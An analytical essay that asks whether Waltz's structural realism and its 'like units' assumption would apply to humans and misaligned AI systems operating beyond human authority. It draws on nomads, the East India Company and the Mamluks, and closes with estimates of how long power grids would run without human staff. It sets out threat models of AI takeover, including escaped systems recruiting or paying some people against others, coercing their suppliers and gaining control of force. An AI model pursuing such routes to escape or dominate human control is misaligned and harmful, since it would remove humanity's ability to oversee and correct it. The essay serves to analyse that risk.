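# Functional Differentiation Between Humans and AI Systems and Realism's Assumption of Like Units

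## What Waltz meant by like units

Structural realism is a theory of international politics that the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz wanted to explain why states with very different governments, religions and levels of wealth keep ending up in similar situations, above all in balances of power. He argued that the arrangement of a political system explains these outcomes better than the character of its members does. States live in anarchy, which in this literature means only that no authority stands above them, not that there is disorder. Each state therefore has to look after itself, so it balances by building up its own strength or allying with others to counter a stronger or more threatening actor.

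Waltz says that states balance against each other when there is no authority above them. It is unclear whether humans and several separate misaligned AI systems (AI systems that pursue goals their developers or users did not intend) would do the same in that situation. One reason for doubt is that Waltz describes states as "like units", actors that all do much the same jobs. Humans and AI systems do different jobs, at least for now, since AI systems need people to supply their electricity, hardware and repairs. Waltz wrote about states, so placing AI systems in his categories is an inference from his work, and a loose idea of what he meant by "like units" can easily lead to a wrong one.

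### The three parts of a political structure

Waltz separates a political system into its units, which are the actors, and its structure, which is how they are positioned relative to one another. He deliberately leaves everything about the actors themselves out of his description of structure, including their ideologies, their leaders' temperaments, and whether they are on good terms. If very different actors behave alike whenever they occupy similar positions, part of the explanation must lie in the positions, and a theorist can find it only by keeping position separate from character.

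He describes a political structure by three things:

- the ordering principle, meaning whether some parts have the right to command and others the duty to obey (hierarchy), or no part has any such right over another (anarchy);
- the functions of the units, meaning which part does which task;
- the distribution of capabilities, meaning how strong each unit is compared with the rest.

Inside a country, all of these matter. Waltz compares British prime ministers with American presidents. Both countries are democracies with a legislature and an executive, but they divide the work between these bodies differently. A prime minister governs through a majority in Parliament and usually gets the job after long service there, so he or she has to hold the party together and tends to move only as fast as the party will go. A president wins a separate election and then has to bargain with a Congress he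 or she does not lead. To predict how either will behave, one has to know which office does what.

The ordering principle among states is anarchy, meaning that states are formally equal and none may give another orders. This raises a puzzle, because the word "structure" suggests an organiser and the international system has none. Waltz borrowed his solution from economics. Firms that each try to make money create a market that nobody designed but that constrains them all, so a firm that ignores prices goes bankrupt whatever its owner intended. Waltz argues that states, each trying to survive, likewise produce an international system that none of them planned and none can easily escape.

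Waltz then drops the functions of units from the definition, but only for anarchic systems. He argues very briefly, on page 93, that anarchy means the units merely coordinate with one another, which implies that they are the same. The fuller reasoning seems to be as follows. Commanding and obeying are different jobs, so a hierarchy always has parts that differ, and because a hierarchy can divide its jobs in many ways, a description of one has to include who does what. Under anarchy nobody assigns jobs, so each unit has to handle the whole range of tasks for itself, and the units end up alike. As long as international systems are anarchic, function does not vary between them, so it cannot explain why they differ. The definition is left with anarchy, which all international systems share, and the distribution of capabilities, which changes. In practice, Waltz measures the distribution by counting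 the great powers.

Waltz kept to this scheme two decades later in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). He writes that new weapons and new means of transport and communication change what the units can do but do not change the structure. He considers nuclear weapons the greatest such change in modern history, but he argues that international politics remained a realm of self-help, in which each actor must provide for its own survival because it can rely on no one else to do so. A change in the number of great powers, however, does alter the structure. When there are more than two, states depend on allies as well as on their own efforts, and they find it harder to judge the strength of coalitions.

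By the same reasoning, a government's use of an AI system for planning or fighting would be a change inside a unit, while an AI system that acted on its own account might itself count as a unit. Waltz did not have such a system in mind, but he did not limit self-help to states. On page 111 of the 1979 book, he writes that people and corporations in anarchy, like states, must rely on their own means and arrangements.

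The political scientist John Ruggie, in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* (1983), brought out what is distinctive here by setting Waltz beside Immanuel Wallerstein, a sociologist who explained world politics by unequal exchange between economic units. For Wallerstein the thing to look at is who trades what with whom, and on what terms. For Waltz it is who has authority over whom, and since between states nobody has any, everything else rests on self-help by political units. The contrast bears directly on AI, because the fact that AI systems need people is in the first place a fact about exchange. (Ruggie was also among the critics who thought that Waltz had dropped functions too quickly.)

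### Alike in tasks, not in abilities

Waltz sets out the like-units claim on pages 93 to 97. By calling states like units, he means that they are all sovereign, each an autonomous political unit. He accepts that they vary enormously in size, wealth, power and form of government, and his own examples put Costa Rica beside the Soviet Union and Gambia beside the United States. But they all have to perform the same tasks. Each makes laws, carries them out and interprets them, raises revenue, and defends itself. Waltz writes: "The differences are of capability, not of function." Gambia has far fewer resources than the United States and may do some of these tasks badly, but it still does them all itself rather than leaving its courts or taxes to its neighbours.

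A police force and a health ministry each do work that the other does not do at all, so neither is a weaker version of the other. This is the sort of difference Waltz means by functional differentiation, in which the parts of a system perform different tasks. He finds plenty of it inside states and little between them.

Waltz also observes that each state supplies from its own resources most of the food, clothing, housing and transport that its citizens use, and that all but the smallest do much more business at home than abroad. But a state does not have to be self-sufficient to count as a unit. Waltz writes "most", and a page earlier he says that "To be sovereign and to be dependent are not contradictory conditions." On his account, a sovereign state decides for itself how to cope with its problems, including whether to seek help from others and accept the limits on its freedom that come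 with that help. Other states may press it so hard that it can do almost nothing it would like to do, but it still makes the decision.

A state does not have to be self-sufficient to be a like unit under Waltz's definition. Singapore imports nearly all its food and has long bought much of its water from Malaysia, but it is as much a like unit as France.

Waltz's account of like units combines two ideas, autonomy (each unit sets its own course) and duplication (each unit does roughly what the others do). He had no reason to separate them, because among states they nearly always go together. AI systems could have autonomy without duplication. An AI system that had escaped its developers' control and chose its own course would be autonomous in Waltz's sense even while people ran the power stations it drew on, but it would not be doing the same work as those people. This is an inference, as Waltz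 nowhere discusses a unit of this kind. Whether his explanation of balancing applies to such a system largely depends on which of the two ideas the explanation uses.

Waltz knew that states were never the only actors in world politics, and critics in the 1970s pointed to multinational corporations. He replied that a theorist defines a structure by its major actors, just as an economist defines a market dominated by a few giant firms by those firms and leaves out the small ones. He thought states were still the major actors because in a crisis they rewrote the rules under which everyone else operated. States also tend to last, whereas many firms die. These criteria for counting as a unit are power and endurance, and an actor could in principle meet them without being a state.

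### Why states do not divide their labour

If every state does every job for itself, the world loses a great deal. States could make themselves richer by dividing up more of the production of goods, and Waltz points out that they could also divide up political management and military defence. On pages 104 to 107 he explains why they mostly don't.

Waltz begins inside a country, where people specialise. The tailor makes the cobbler's trousers and the cobbler makes the tailor's shoes. Kansas sends beef and wheat to Washington in return for protection and regulation. Each side could perhaps learn to live without the other, but breaking the connection would badly hurt both. They accept this dependence because they live under a government. The tailor does not have to keep a weapon in the shop in case the cobbler uses a good year's profits to attack him, so he can put all his effort into tailoring.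 The people who specialise most tend to gain the most, others follow them, and the parts of the society grow less alike and more dependent on one another.

Anarchy creates the opposite incentives. Waltz writes that like units "coact", each doing the same sorts of things for itself, while unlike units "interact", exchanging different things and coming to need one another. He calls the close ties among a country's specialised parts integration and the looser ties among states interdependence. States do divide some labour among themselves, because they differ in what they can produce, but he thinks this division is slight compared with the one within them. He describes the imperative within a state as "specialize" and the imperative among states as "take care of yourself".

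He gives two reasons why states hold back from cooperation that would make all of them richer.

The first is called relative gains. A state that feels insecure has to ask who would gain more from a deal, not just whether it would gain itself. Waltz imagines two states dividing a gain two to one, and remarks that the state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other. As an invented example, suppose each state starts with 100 units of capability, and a deal between them creates 30 more, of which one state gets 20 and the other 10. Both are better off, but they now stand at 120 to 110. After ten such deals they stand at 300 to 200, and the weaker state has doubled its capability but faces a neighbour 50% stronger than itself. If it had reason to fear that neighbour, it might have done better to refuse the first deal.

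This can happen even if neither state is hostile, as long as each is uncertain about what the other will want later. In the later article, Waltz writes that without an authority above it, a state cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy. The same two-to-one split between a tailor and a cobbler would do no harm, because the police would still come if the richer man turned violent.

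The other reason is fear of dependence, which would apply even if the two sides split every gain equally. The more a state specialises, the more it relies on others for goods it no longer makes, and they may stop supplying them. Waltz says that states, like other organisations, try either to control what they depend on or to depend on it less. He thinks this explains two kinds of behaviour that look like opposites. A state may deal with its dependence by conquering the territory its oil comes from or by paying extra to grow its own grain.

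Waltz concedes that small and poorly endowed states put up with dependence because resisting it would demand too much of them. He repeats this qualification in his 2000 article, where he says that states avoid excessive dependence on goods that others might withhold in a crisis or a war "if they can afford to", and cites Japan's managed trade as an example. He adds that when everyone seems likely to sink or swim together, those able to swim separately find it attractive to do so. His claim is therefore about what actors try to do when they have the means, so an actor that remains heavily dependent because it has no alternative is not a counterexample.

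Waltz considers interdependence a weak force, whether for peace or for war. He grants that it brings contact and mutual understanding, but holds that it also creates more occasions for quarrels. Tightly linked countries can hardly act without getting in each other's way, and each is tempted to treat the other's affairs as its own and try to control them. Before the First World War, Norman Angell had believed that states would not fight unprofitable wars, yet Germany and Britain fought a long and bloody war despite being each other's second-best customers.

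That case refutes the idea that heavy trade makes war impossible. It tells us much less about whether trade makes war rarer, since we can't count the wars that trade prevented. Waltz acknowledges in a footnote that the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett had strongly affirmed that interdependence and democracy together promote peace. His better argument is that close economic ties are more an effect of political order than a cause of it. People inside a country let themselves become deeply dependent on one another because they already expect the peace to hold. Soviet planners had made the country's regions unusually interdependent, with huge factories relying on each other's products, and the state still broke up. Yugoslavia also broke up, once outside political pressure on it had eased. Two cases are a small sample, and both federations had other problems, but the conclusion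 fits the rest of Waltz's theory, in which authority has to exist before actors can safely specialise.

### How balancing follows

In deriving balancing on pages 116 to 128 of the 1979 book, Waltz assumes that states seek at a minimum to preserve themselves and at a maximum to dominate everyone else. He picks survival because a state needs it to pursue nearly any other goal, such as wealth, glory or being left in peace, though he does not suppose that every act of every state aims at survival. His theory applies where two or more states exist together, with no superior to rescue a weakening state or forbid any state the use of force.

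A state that neglects its own defence in such a system will suffer for it sooner or later. A much stronger neighbour is a danger to a weaker state even if that neighbour has done nothing, an idea that Waltz, in the later article, finds already in Immanuel Kant. So the weaker state tries to offset the other's strength. It can make internal efforts, such as raising output, building up its forces or finding a cleverer strategy, and external efforts, by strengthening its own alliance or weakening the opposing one. When enough states do these things, the outcome is a balance of power.

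In Waltz's view, no state has to want a balance for one to form. Some may want to dominate, and the others stop them. States don't have to be especially rational either, because if some do well by a given method, the rest will copy them or fall behind. Waltz also argues that two states are enough for balancing, contrary to the common opinion that it needs at least three so that they can change sides. Two states have no one else to ally with, but each can respond to the other by building up its own strength, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

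Waltz argues that secondary states, when free to choose, tend to join the weaker side, provided the coalition is strong enough to have some chance of holding out. If they helped the strongest power win, they would then have to live beside a power that nobody could restrain. Republican France and tsarist Russia, for example, formed an alliance in 1894 although they had little in common apart from their worry about Germany. Waltz accepts that joining the strongest side to share in its success, which political scientists call bandwagoning, is common where the losers are safe. When American politicians compete for their party's presidential nomination, those who drop out often line up behind the winner, who will not destroy them and may give them jobs.

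Waltz predicts only that states will try to balance and that a balance that has broken down will form again in some way. He does not claim that any particular balance will last or that every state will respond in time, and he does not say how long the recovery will take. This makes the theory hard to test, because a long stretch without a balance could mean either that the theory is wrong or that one will still form.

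None of these steps depends on who grows the food or runs the power stations. Waltz does rely on autonomy, since an actor that cannot choose its own course cannot choose to balance. On page 121 he says that balance-of-power politics has only two requirements, that the order be anarchic and that the units in it wish to survive. He does not require the units to perform the same functions.

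## Whether anarchy makes units alike

Waltz does not think units must be alike for balancing to occur, but he thinks anarchy makes them alike. If he is right, differences in function between humans and AI systems would tend to disappear as the two competed. Otherwise, they might keep doing different work for a long time with no authority above them. In that case, it would help to know how unlike actors have treated one another in the past.

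### Imitation and elimination

Waltz argues that competition makes states copy their more successful rivals or fall behind. In *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics*, his introduction to a 1986 volume of essays for and against Waltz, the political scientist Robert Keohane notes that on this account competing states imitate each other and become socialised to their system. Waltz's best example of imitation is the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned campaigns in peacetime. The other continental powers and Japan copied it after Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. Britain and the United States did not, because, Waltz argues, they were outside the immediate competition. His example of socialisation is the Bolsheviks. Trotsky took over the Russian foreign ministry expecting to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and close it down, but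 within five years Soviet diplomats were negotiating with capitalist governments at Genoa.

These examples concern methods more than functions. France had an army before 1870, so by copying the Prussian staff it did the same job in a new way. Waltz needs the other half of his argument, the fear of dependence, to get from competition to likeness of function. If every state acted on that fear for every important task, they would all end up performing the same tasks. Ruggie writes in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* that self-help compels states to try to be functionally alike, which leaves open that they may fail. AI systems that feared depending on people would have the motive Waltz describes, but whether they could act on it is an engineering question outside the scope of a theory of international politics.

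Elimination is the weaker part of the mechanism, at least for states. Waltz himself observes that states seldom die, so competition can't be eliminating the unfit very quickly. The Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns with no common territory and no sovereign, defeated the king of Denmark in 1370 and held its last general assembly in 1669. It eventually gave way to territorial states, as Waltz would expect, but only about three centuries after that victory.

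Waltz's inference from anarchy to likeness describes a tendency, and an actor may lag behind it because it lacks the means or the wish to follow. In *Reflections on Theory of International Politics*, his reply to his critics in Keohane's volume, he writes that structures "shape and shove" but do not determine what states do. In his example, Bismarck's 1879 alliance with Austria-Hungary should have provoked a counter-alliance, but Bismarck's skill as a diplomat delayed it until 1894. Waltz also remarks that Japan could become a great power but had not been inclined to.

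### Medieval Europe

Ruggie's main objection to Waltz concerns the Middle Ages. He points out that Waltz counts medieval Europe as an anarchy, and that neither the pope nor the Holy Roman emperor had central authority over it. Yet its political actors were of many kinds, including kings, cities, trade associations, leagues of merchants and even universities. Any of them might have the right to send an ambassador, depending on the rank of the parties and the business at hand.

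Their powers also overlapped. A lord held land as a fief, which gave him duties to the lord above him and personal authority over the people living on it. Several people commonly held titles to the same land, and two rulers could each be the other's vassal for different regions. Ruggie borrows an example from the historian Joseph Strayer, in which a king of France sends three letters on the same day. They go to the count of Flanders, his unruly vassal; the count of Luxembourg, a prince of the Empire who also draws a pension from the French king; and the king of Sicily, who rules a sovereign state and is a prince of the French royal house. It is hard to say which of these letters was foreign policy. As late as the 1540s, each of the French king's four secretaries of state handled a quarter of France and the foreign countries beyond it.

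Ruggie calls this arrangement heteronomous, meaning that several authorities had claims over the same people and places. Under modern sovereignty, each state has exclusive authority inside its own borders. He considers the shift to sovereignty the most important change in international politics in a thousand years. He argues that Waltz's theory can't even describe it, because Europe was an anarchy both before and after, and it would be absurd to attribute the change to a different distribution of capabilities.

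Ruggie traces the fault to the word "differentiation", which Waltz took to mean that units differ in what they do. Ruggie says that it refers to separateness, or the principle that determines where one unit ends and the next begins. Two families on either side of a wall are separate in a different way from two families who share a kitchen, whether or not they do the same work. On this reading, Waltz had no reason to drop the second part of his definition for anarchic systems, since even units that perform the same tasks have to be marked off from one another.

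Ruggie's point raises a difficulty about AI systems that is separate from the tasks they perform. One model can run as thousands of copies on machines that a company owns, in a country whose laws bind the company. If some copies began to pursue aims of their own, it would be unclear whether to count them as one unit or many, and people would still have claims on the machines. These overlapping claims look more like those on a fief than like the claims of two states on either side of a border. This is an inference, since Ruggie was writing about property and sovereignty.

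Medieval Europe offers an example of balancing between unlike units. Ruggie cites Strayer's finding that the papacy's claims to authority over all Christendom provoked balancing against it. The pope and the kings did different jobs and fought over the boundary between them, but the kings still resisted a power that threatened to stand above them.

### How Waltz answered

In his 1986 reply, Waltz did not restore functions to his definition, but he accepted that change has to begin among the units. In his account, a structure preserves itself by rewarding behaviour that fits it and punishing behaviour that does not. Ruggie had complained that the theory explains how the international system reproduces itself but not how it could turn into something else. Waltz treats this as a limit of any theory of structure. He says that economists get along well with separate theories for markets and firms,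 and that a theory applies only as long as the conditions it assumes essentially hold.

That is a fair defence of a theory about states, but it is less helpful for AI systems, because it is unclear whether a new kind of actor would leave those conditions in place.

Waltz writes that balance-of-power politics has been "practiced over the millennia by many different types of political units", and names ancient China and India and the Greek and Italian city-states. These examples show that many kinds of actor can balance, which gives some support to extending the theory beyond states. In most of them, though, the units resembled their own rivals, as when Greek cities balanced against other Greek cities, so we can learn little from them about systems in which very different kinds of actor face each other.

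### Other ways for units to differ

Barry Buzan, Charles Jones and Richard Little took up that possibility in *The Logic of Anarchy* (1993). They wanted to repair Waltz's framework, partly by treating anarchy and likeness as separate questions. A system without a ruler may contain like units or unlike ones. Competition may push units towards likeness, as Waltz says, but theorists should use history to find out whether it has made them alike in a given system, rather than settle the question by definition.

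Later, Buzan and Albert (2010), in *Differentiation*, went back to the sociology from which the concept came. They distinguish three ways in which the parts of a society can be marked off from each other:

- segmentary differentiation, in which the parts are equal and do similar things, like the clans of a tribal society or Waltz's states;
- stratified differentiation, in which some parts rank above others, as in a caste system or an empire;
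- functional differentiation, in which the parts specialise in different activities, such as law, science or trade.

All three kinds of differentiation can exist in the same society, so the question is which of them shapes it most. Today's world has formally equal states, great powers with special privileges, and an increasingly autonomous world economy. Buzan and Albert argue that Waltz looked only at the functions of government and so never dealt with functional differentiation in the full sense. In their view, his distinction between like and unlike units is mostly a distinction between equal and ranked ones.

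Ranking and specialising are easy to confuse, and the difference matters for AI. If AI systems did most of the world's research while people maintained the power grid, the two would have different functions, but either side might command the other, or neither might. The Mamluks and the East India Company each rose from the bottom of the ranking to the top while still depending on other people's work.

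The American political scientist Jack Donnelly goes further and denies that Waltz's picture fits even the great-power systems it was made for. In *The Tripartite Conception of Structure*, Donnelly (2023) argues that these systems are hierarchical, with states above other actors and great powers above other states. He compares counting the great powers to describing a society's distribution of wealth by counting its billionaires. In another chapter of the same book, *Functional Differentiation and Distribution of Capabilities*, he adds that nonstate actors plainly perform different functions from states, and that Waltz himself gave the great powers a managerial role that lesser powers lack.

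Waltz can reasonably answer that the great powers manage the system because they are strong. If one declined, another could take over its role, so the difference looks like one of capability. Nonstate actors are harder for him to explain. The International Committee of the Red Cross visits prisoners of war on behalf of both sides, which neither side could do for itself because the enemy would not trust it. Waltz can reply that such bodies are too weak to count as major actors, but that reply would fail for an AI system that was both powerful and specialised.

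Donnelly (2013) used simple bands of hunter-gatherers as a counterexample in an earlier talk, *Anarchy is not an Ordering Principle, Anarchy Has No Effects*. Each band provides for itself and none rules another, so they fit Waltz's model of anarchy perfectly, yet Donnelly holds that they do not balance or compete for relative gains. A defender of Waltz could reply that a band, unlike a state, can usually walk away from a dangerous neighbour, but would then be conceding that the behaviour depends on something besides anarchy and likeness. Together with the medieval kings who balanced against a pope, the bands suggest that likeness is neither sufficient nor necessary for balancing.

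### Two kinds of solidarity

Waltz took much of his thinking about like and unlike parts from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who asked in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893) what holds a society together. Durkheim thought that small, simple societies cohere because their members resemble each other and share the same beliefs. He called this mechanical solidarity. Such a society consists of similar groups, and if one leaves, the rest can carry on. He thought that large modern societies cohere because their members do different things and need each other, as the organs of a body do. He called this organic solidarity. Waltz applied the mechanical type to relations among states and the organic type to life within them.

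Durkheim also had a theory of how a society moves from one type to the other, and it seems to contradict Waltz. As populations grow and people deal with each other more often, those who do the same work compete more. They can ease the competition by specialising, since a shoemaker and a hatter don't have to fight over customers. Durkheim therefore thought competition made people less alike, whereas Waltz expects it to make states more alike. Ruggie makes this point in criticising Waltz for leaving out what Durkheim called dynamic density, meaning the quantity, speed and variety of the dealings in a society. If more contact leads to more specialisation, a crowded and busy international system should not stay an anarchy of like units for ever.

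Durkheim and Waltz can largely be reconciled, because Durkheim held that competition can produce a division of labour only among people who already belong to a society. Where competitors have no ties, he thought, it drives them further apart. This comes close to Waltz's example of the tailor and cobbler, who dare to specialise because they live under a government, although Durkheim put more weight on shared morals than on police. If both are right, greater contact between humans and AI systems would not by itself lead them to specialise peacefully, because they would first need some common rules.

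Critics have objected to Waltz's borrowing from Durkheim. Buzan and Albert point out that mechanical solidarity is a kind of society, with a shared identity and punishments for offenders, whereas Waltz kept the similar parts and left out what bound them together. Barkdull (1995), in *Waltz, Durkheim, and International Relations*, argues that the present international system suits neither of Durkheim's main types and fits best among the "abnormal forms" of the division of labour that Durkheim described at the end of his book.

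One of those abnormal forms is the forced division of labour. People perform different tasks and depend on each other, as in the healthy version, but some do their tasks only because others compel them or because they are in no position to refuse. Durkheim has in mind a class that must accept any price for its work in order to live, bargaining with a class that has the resources to wait. Their exchange may be legally voluntary, but he thinks it breeds conflict instead of solidarity. So for Durkheim, solidarity depends on whether each side can refuse, as well as on mutual need.

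Buzan and Albert find a related idea in Waltz's later writing, where the change from like units to specialised ones is full of conflict and creates ranks as well as functions. The stronger units impose a division of labour on the weaker ones. Different kinds of actors have often met with no authority above them, and three such cases are especially useful here. The historians who study these cases do not write about AI, so every comparison with AI systems is an inference.

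### Steppe nomads and China

The herding peoples of the Eurasian steppe had plenty of meat, milk, wool and horses but produced much less grain, cloth and metalware. The anthropologist Anatoly Khazanov argued in *Nomads and the Outside World* (1984) that specialised herding could never be self-sufficient. A drought or a hard winter could wipe out a herd, and even in good years nomads wanted goods that only settled people made in quantity. They traded for these goods when they could, and otherwise raided, exacted tribute or conquered.

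The anthropologist Thomas Barfield, in *The Perilous Frontier* (1989), explained how this worked on China's northern border. The Xiongnu, a nomadic confederation, trapped the first Han emperor in 200 BC. Within a few years the Han were sending the Xiongnu ruler regular gifts of silk, wine and grain. When the gifts or the border markets fell short, the Xiongnu raided, then offered peace on better terms. They generally did not try to hold Chinese farmland, where their horsemen would have lost the advantage of mobility. Barfield concluded that the great steppe confederations lived off a rich and united China and tended to rise and fall with it. When a rebellion nearly destroyed the Tang dynasty in the 750s, the Uighurs, then the leading steppe power, sent cavalry to help save it and profited greatly from the silk they received afterwards.

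China was the richer and more populous side, but it needed horses, and its armies had trouble feeding themselves on the steppe. For long periods neither side could get rid of the other without unacceptable losses. They balanced against each other rather than merging into a single society with a settled division of labour. In 138 BC the Han sent an envoy far to the west to seek an alliance with the Yuezhi, nomads whom the Xiongnu had driven from their lands. The Yuezhi declined, but in 71 BC another nomadic people, the Wusun, joined the agrarian Han in a successful campaign against the Xiongnu.

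Nicola Di Cosmo, a historian of Inner Asia, disputes how much the nomads needed China. In *Ancient China and Its Enemies* (2002) and earlier work, he points to archaeological evidence of farming on the steppe. He links the rise of the Xiongnu to a Chinese invasion of their pastures in 215 BC, and he sees tribute largely as a way for their rulers to support a court and an army. If he is right, the nomads acted less from dependence and more from insecurity than Khazanov and Barfield thought, which would make the case fit Waltz's theory better.

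Like the nomads, AI systems outside human control would need goods from a population that lives quite differently and that they do not govern. They too might find it easier to threaten their suppliers than to replace them, and might even protect a supplier from collapse. But a nomad who received no silk still had his herd and could raise his children as herders without China's help, whereas an AI system that lost its electricity would stop running. Data centres are also fixed in place, while the nomads could retreat where Chinese armies struggled to follow.

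The balance of force on the steppe did not last. The Mongols conquered northern China in the early thirteenth century, and some of them proposed clearing away the farmers to make pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser to the khan Ögedei, talked him out of it by estimating how much silver, silk and grain the farmers would pay in tax. The farmers were spared because they were useful, but they remained under Mongol rule.

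### The East India Company

In *International Order in Diversity* (2015), Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman use the Indian Ocean to argue against the idea that competition makes political units alike. Empires, smaller kingdoms and company-states, their term for businesses with many of the powers of a state, shared the region for centuries without converging on one form. The English East India Company, founded in 1600, was a company-state whose charters came to allow it to raise troops, make war, run courts and mint coins. For a century and a half it dealt with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India and had perhaps twenty times the population of England.

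One reason they give is that the Europeans mainly wanted trade and control of the sea, while the Asian empires cared more about land and the taxes it yielded, so the two sides often sought different things. Another is that both were used to layered authority, in which one ruler could hold rights under another. A company could run a fortified port and still acknowledge the emperor. The second reason gives Waltz a partial defence, since a relationship in which one party formally submits to another is not purely anarchic.

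The Company was by far the more dependent side in its relationship with India. It bought cotton cloth and saltpetre there, borrowed from Indian bankers and relied on local people for almost everything on land. The Mughals gained silver and customs revenue, which they valued but could do without. They also had a much stronger army. When the Company went to war with them in 1686, it lost. Mughal allies besieged Bombay, and in 1690 the Company had to ask for pardon and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees before it could resume trading.

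The Mughal Empire broke up into rival provinces after 1707, and the East India Company could take sides in their quarrels. At Plassey in 1757 it beat the ruler of Bengal with a small army made up largely of Indian soldiers, after one of his commanders had agreed to betray him and Indian bankers had backed the plot. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to Bengal's revenue. When famine struck the province in 1769 and 1770, killing a large part of the population, the Company kept collecting taxes. It still depended on Bengal's farmers and weavers, but they could not make it treat them well.

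The case supports both sides of the argument over whether anarchy makes units alike. The Company operated alongside very different actors for generations, which is evidence against quick convergence. But when it had the opportunity, it took on taxation, courts and territorial defence, and became much more like the states around it.

It is also the most worrying of the comparisons with AI. The Company was a specialised actor, weak on land and visibly dependent on others, and it took over by recruiting some of the people it depended on against the rest. AI systems might likewise be able to pay or persuade some people to supply the physical labour they lacked. The Company succeeded chiefly because the Indian rulers were divided, and it had failed badly when it faced a united empire. But the Company was made up of people, and it could be called to account by the British Parliament, which tightened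 its control from 1773 and took over the government of India altogether in 1858. A misaligned AI system that had escaped from its developers would not answer to any such authority.

### The Mamluks

Medieval Egypt's rulers bought boys from outside the Islamic world, at first mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and raised them as soldiers. The boys, known as mamluks, converted to Islam, trained for years and usually received their freedom when they finished. Rulers valued them because they had no family or tribe in Egypt and were supposed to be loyal only to their master. The sultan al-Salih Ayyub built an especially strong regiment. Soon after his death, its members killed his son and heir, and in 1250 they put their own candidates in power. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

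The mamluks did not grow their own food. A mamluk officer received the revenue from a piece of land, and the peasants who worked it fed him, his men and his horses. The regime could not do without the peasants, but they had almost no military power. The result was an orderly division of labour that lasted more than two and a half centuries and is among the clearest examples of what Durkheim meant by a forced one.

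In *The Black Death in Egypt and England* (2005), the economic historian Stuart Borsch compares two countries that each lost a large share of their population to the plague from 1348 on. Landholders in both countries needed the surviving peasants more than before, but only the English peasants benefited. In England, landlords competed for workers, and wages eventually rose. In Egypt, Borsch argues, the mamluk landholders acted together to extract more from the peasants who were left. Peasants fled, the irrigation system decayed, and rural incomes fell.

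Of the three cases, the mamluk case most resembles an AI takeover in how it began. The mamluks' masters selected them, trained them to be loyal and armed them because they were good at their work. A mamluk's sons generally could not follow him into the corps, so the regime also had to keep importing boys from abroad, much as AI systems would need a continuing supply of chips that they could not make themselves. Egypt's rulers made treaties with the Byzantine emperor to keep the slave route past Constantinople open.

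The mamluks, however, were human beings in a society that recognised their right to rule. They defended Egypt against the Mongols, shared a religion with most of the people they taxed, and could have farmed the land themselves if necessary. Their masters had also armed them openly from the start. AI systems that people had not armed would have to gain control of force before they could rule anyone, while people could still cut off their power supply.

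## What AI systems need from people

People could cut off a data centre's electricity, but they could also stop coming to work. How long AI systems kept running would then depend on who had stopped. Losing grid operators would matter within hours, while losing copper miners might not matter for years.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has proposed the milestone of a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning a set of AI systems and infrastructure that could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. Just to keep running on hardware like today's, such a population would need robots to maintain its power supply and buildings. To grow, it would also have to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips, and put up new buildings and power stations. Cotra adds that even AI systems capable of all this work would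 still depend on people if people were running the power plants.

### Electricity

A power grid has to match supply to demand from one second to the next. Automatic controls do most of the matching, but people bring in the fuel, respond to alarms, repair the lines and restart the system after a failure. No one has tested how long a large grid would run without staff. The most detailed estimate comes from *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, in the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope. Its author, Una, drew on many months spent in power plant control rooms and on conversations with other specialists.

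At most coal plants, bulldozers push coal onto a conveyor that fills bunkers inside the plant. Full bunkers last from 8 hours to a little over 24, and operators must handle a critical alarm every one to three hours. Una expects many coal plants to shut down automatically within 12 to 18 hours of losing their staff. Simple gas turbines need much less attention, and Una once worked at a plant where they ran almost unattended for three days at a time. However, gas pipelines would probably keep their pressure for only one to three days. Nuclear plants might keep running for a few days to a week, and hydroelectric plants for days or weeks.

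The grid would fail before most of the plants did. When one plant drops out, the others must make up the difference, and protective equipment disconnects any line or plant that strays outside its limits. Una guesses that scattered blackouts would start after four to six hours and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also says fossil-fuel plants would run for a day at most without fresh fuel, though neither source cites a test. Una's answer is old, since it puts coal's share of American electricity at 51%, and that share is now below a fifth. Gas has taken over much of coal's role, so pipelines are more likely to be the weak point. This shift might add a day or two to the estimate.

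A grid can fail even when it is fully staffed. Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity on 28 April 2025 with their operators at work. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E (2026), Europe's association of grid operators, blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and power plants disconnecting. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the collapse took about 90 seconds, and restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. People could do little in 90 seconds, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that a lack of automation played a part. Better automatic controls might therefore help an unstaffed grid last longer, but restarting it may still require people. During the North American blackout of 2003, Una writes, operators kept one region of western New York running separately from the rest and later used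 it to restart the grid. The region would not have kept running separately without them.

All of this assumes that everyone disappears at once. With some warning and a few remaining staff, operators could split the grid into pieces and cut off most customers. Una estimates that coal plants have 45 to 60 days of fuel on hand, which operators could stretch to six months, and that nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year or more.

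Pandemic planners have studied this slower kind of failure. In *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025) note that one infection can send a whole control-room shift into quarantine, so an energy company without good plans could run out of operators in a few weeks. They add that nuclear plants need refuelling every 18 to 24 months, which takes hundreds of specialists working close together. Far fewer people work in control rooms. In 2020 the New York Power Authority kept 82 control-room operators living at their workplaces, according to the Electricity Forum's *The Power Sector’s Most Crucial COVID-19 Mitigation Strategies*. *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020) describes the literature on the human side of grid resilience as "very poor", because most studies look at storms and cyberattacks.

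An AI system with access to the controls could probably answer many of the alarms itself, since this mostly involves reading instruments and sending commands. It could not push the coal or repair a fallen line. In some places the law also requires people to do the job. The US nuclear regulator (NRC) has required a minimum number of licensed operators on every shift since 1983. Newer rules in the online federal regulations (eCFR) still require enough staff to monitor reactors continually, even at plants classed as "self-reliant". A government could quickly drop such a rule, so the legal dependence on people is weaker than it looks.

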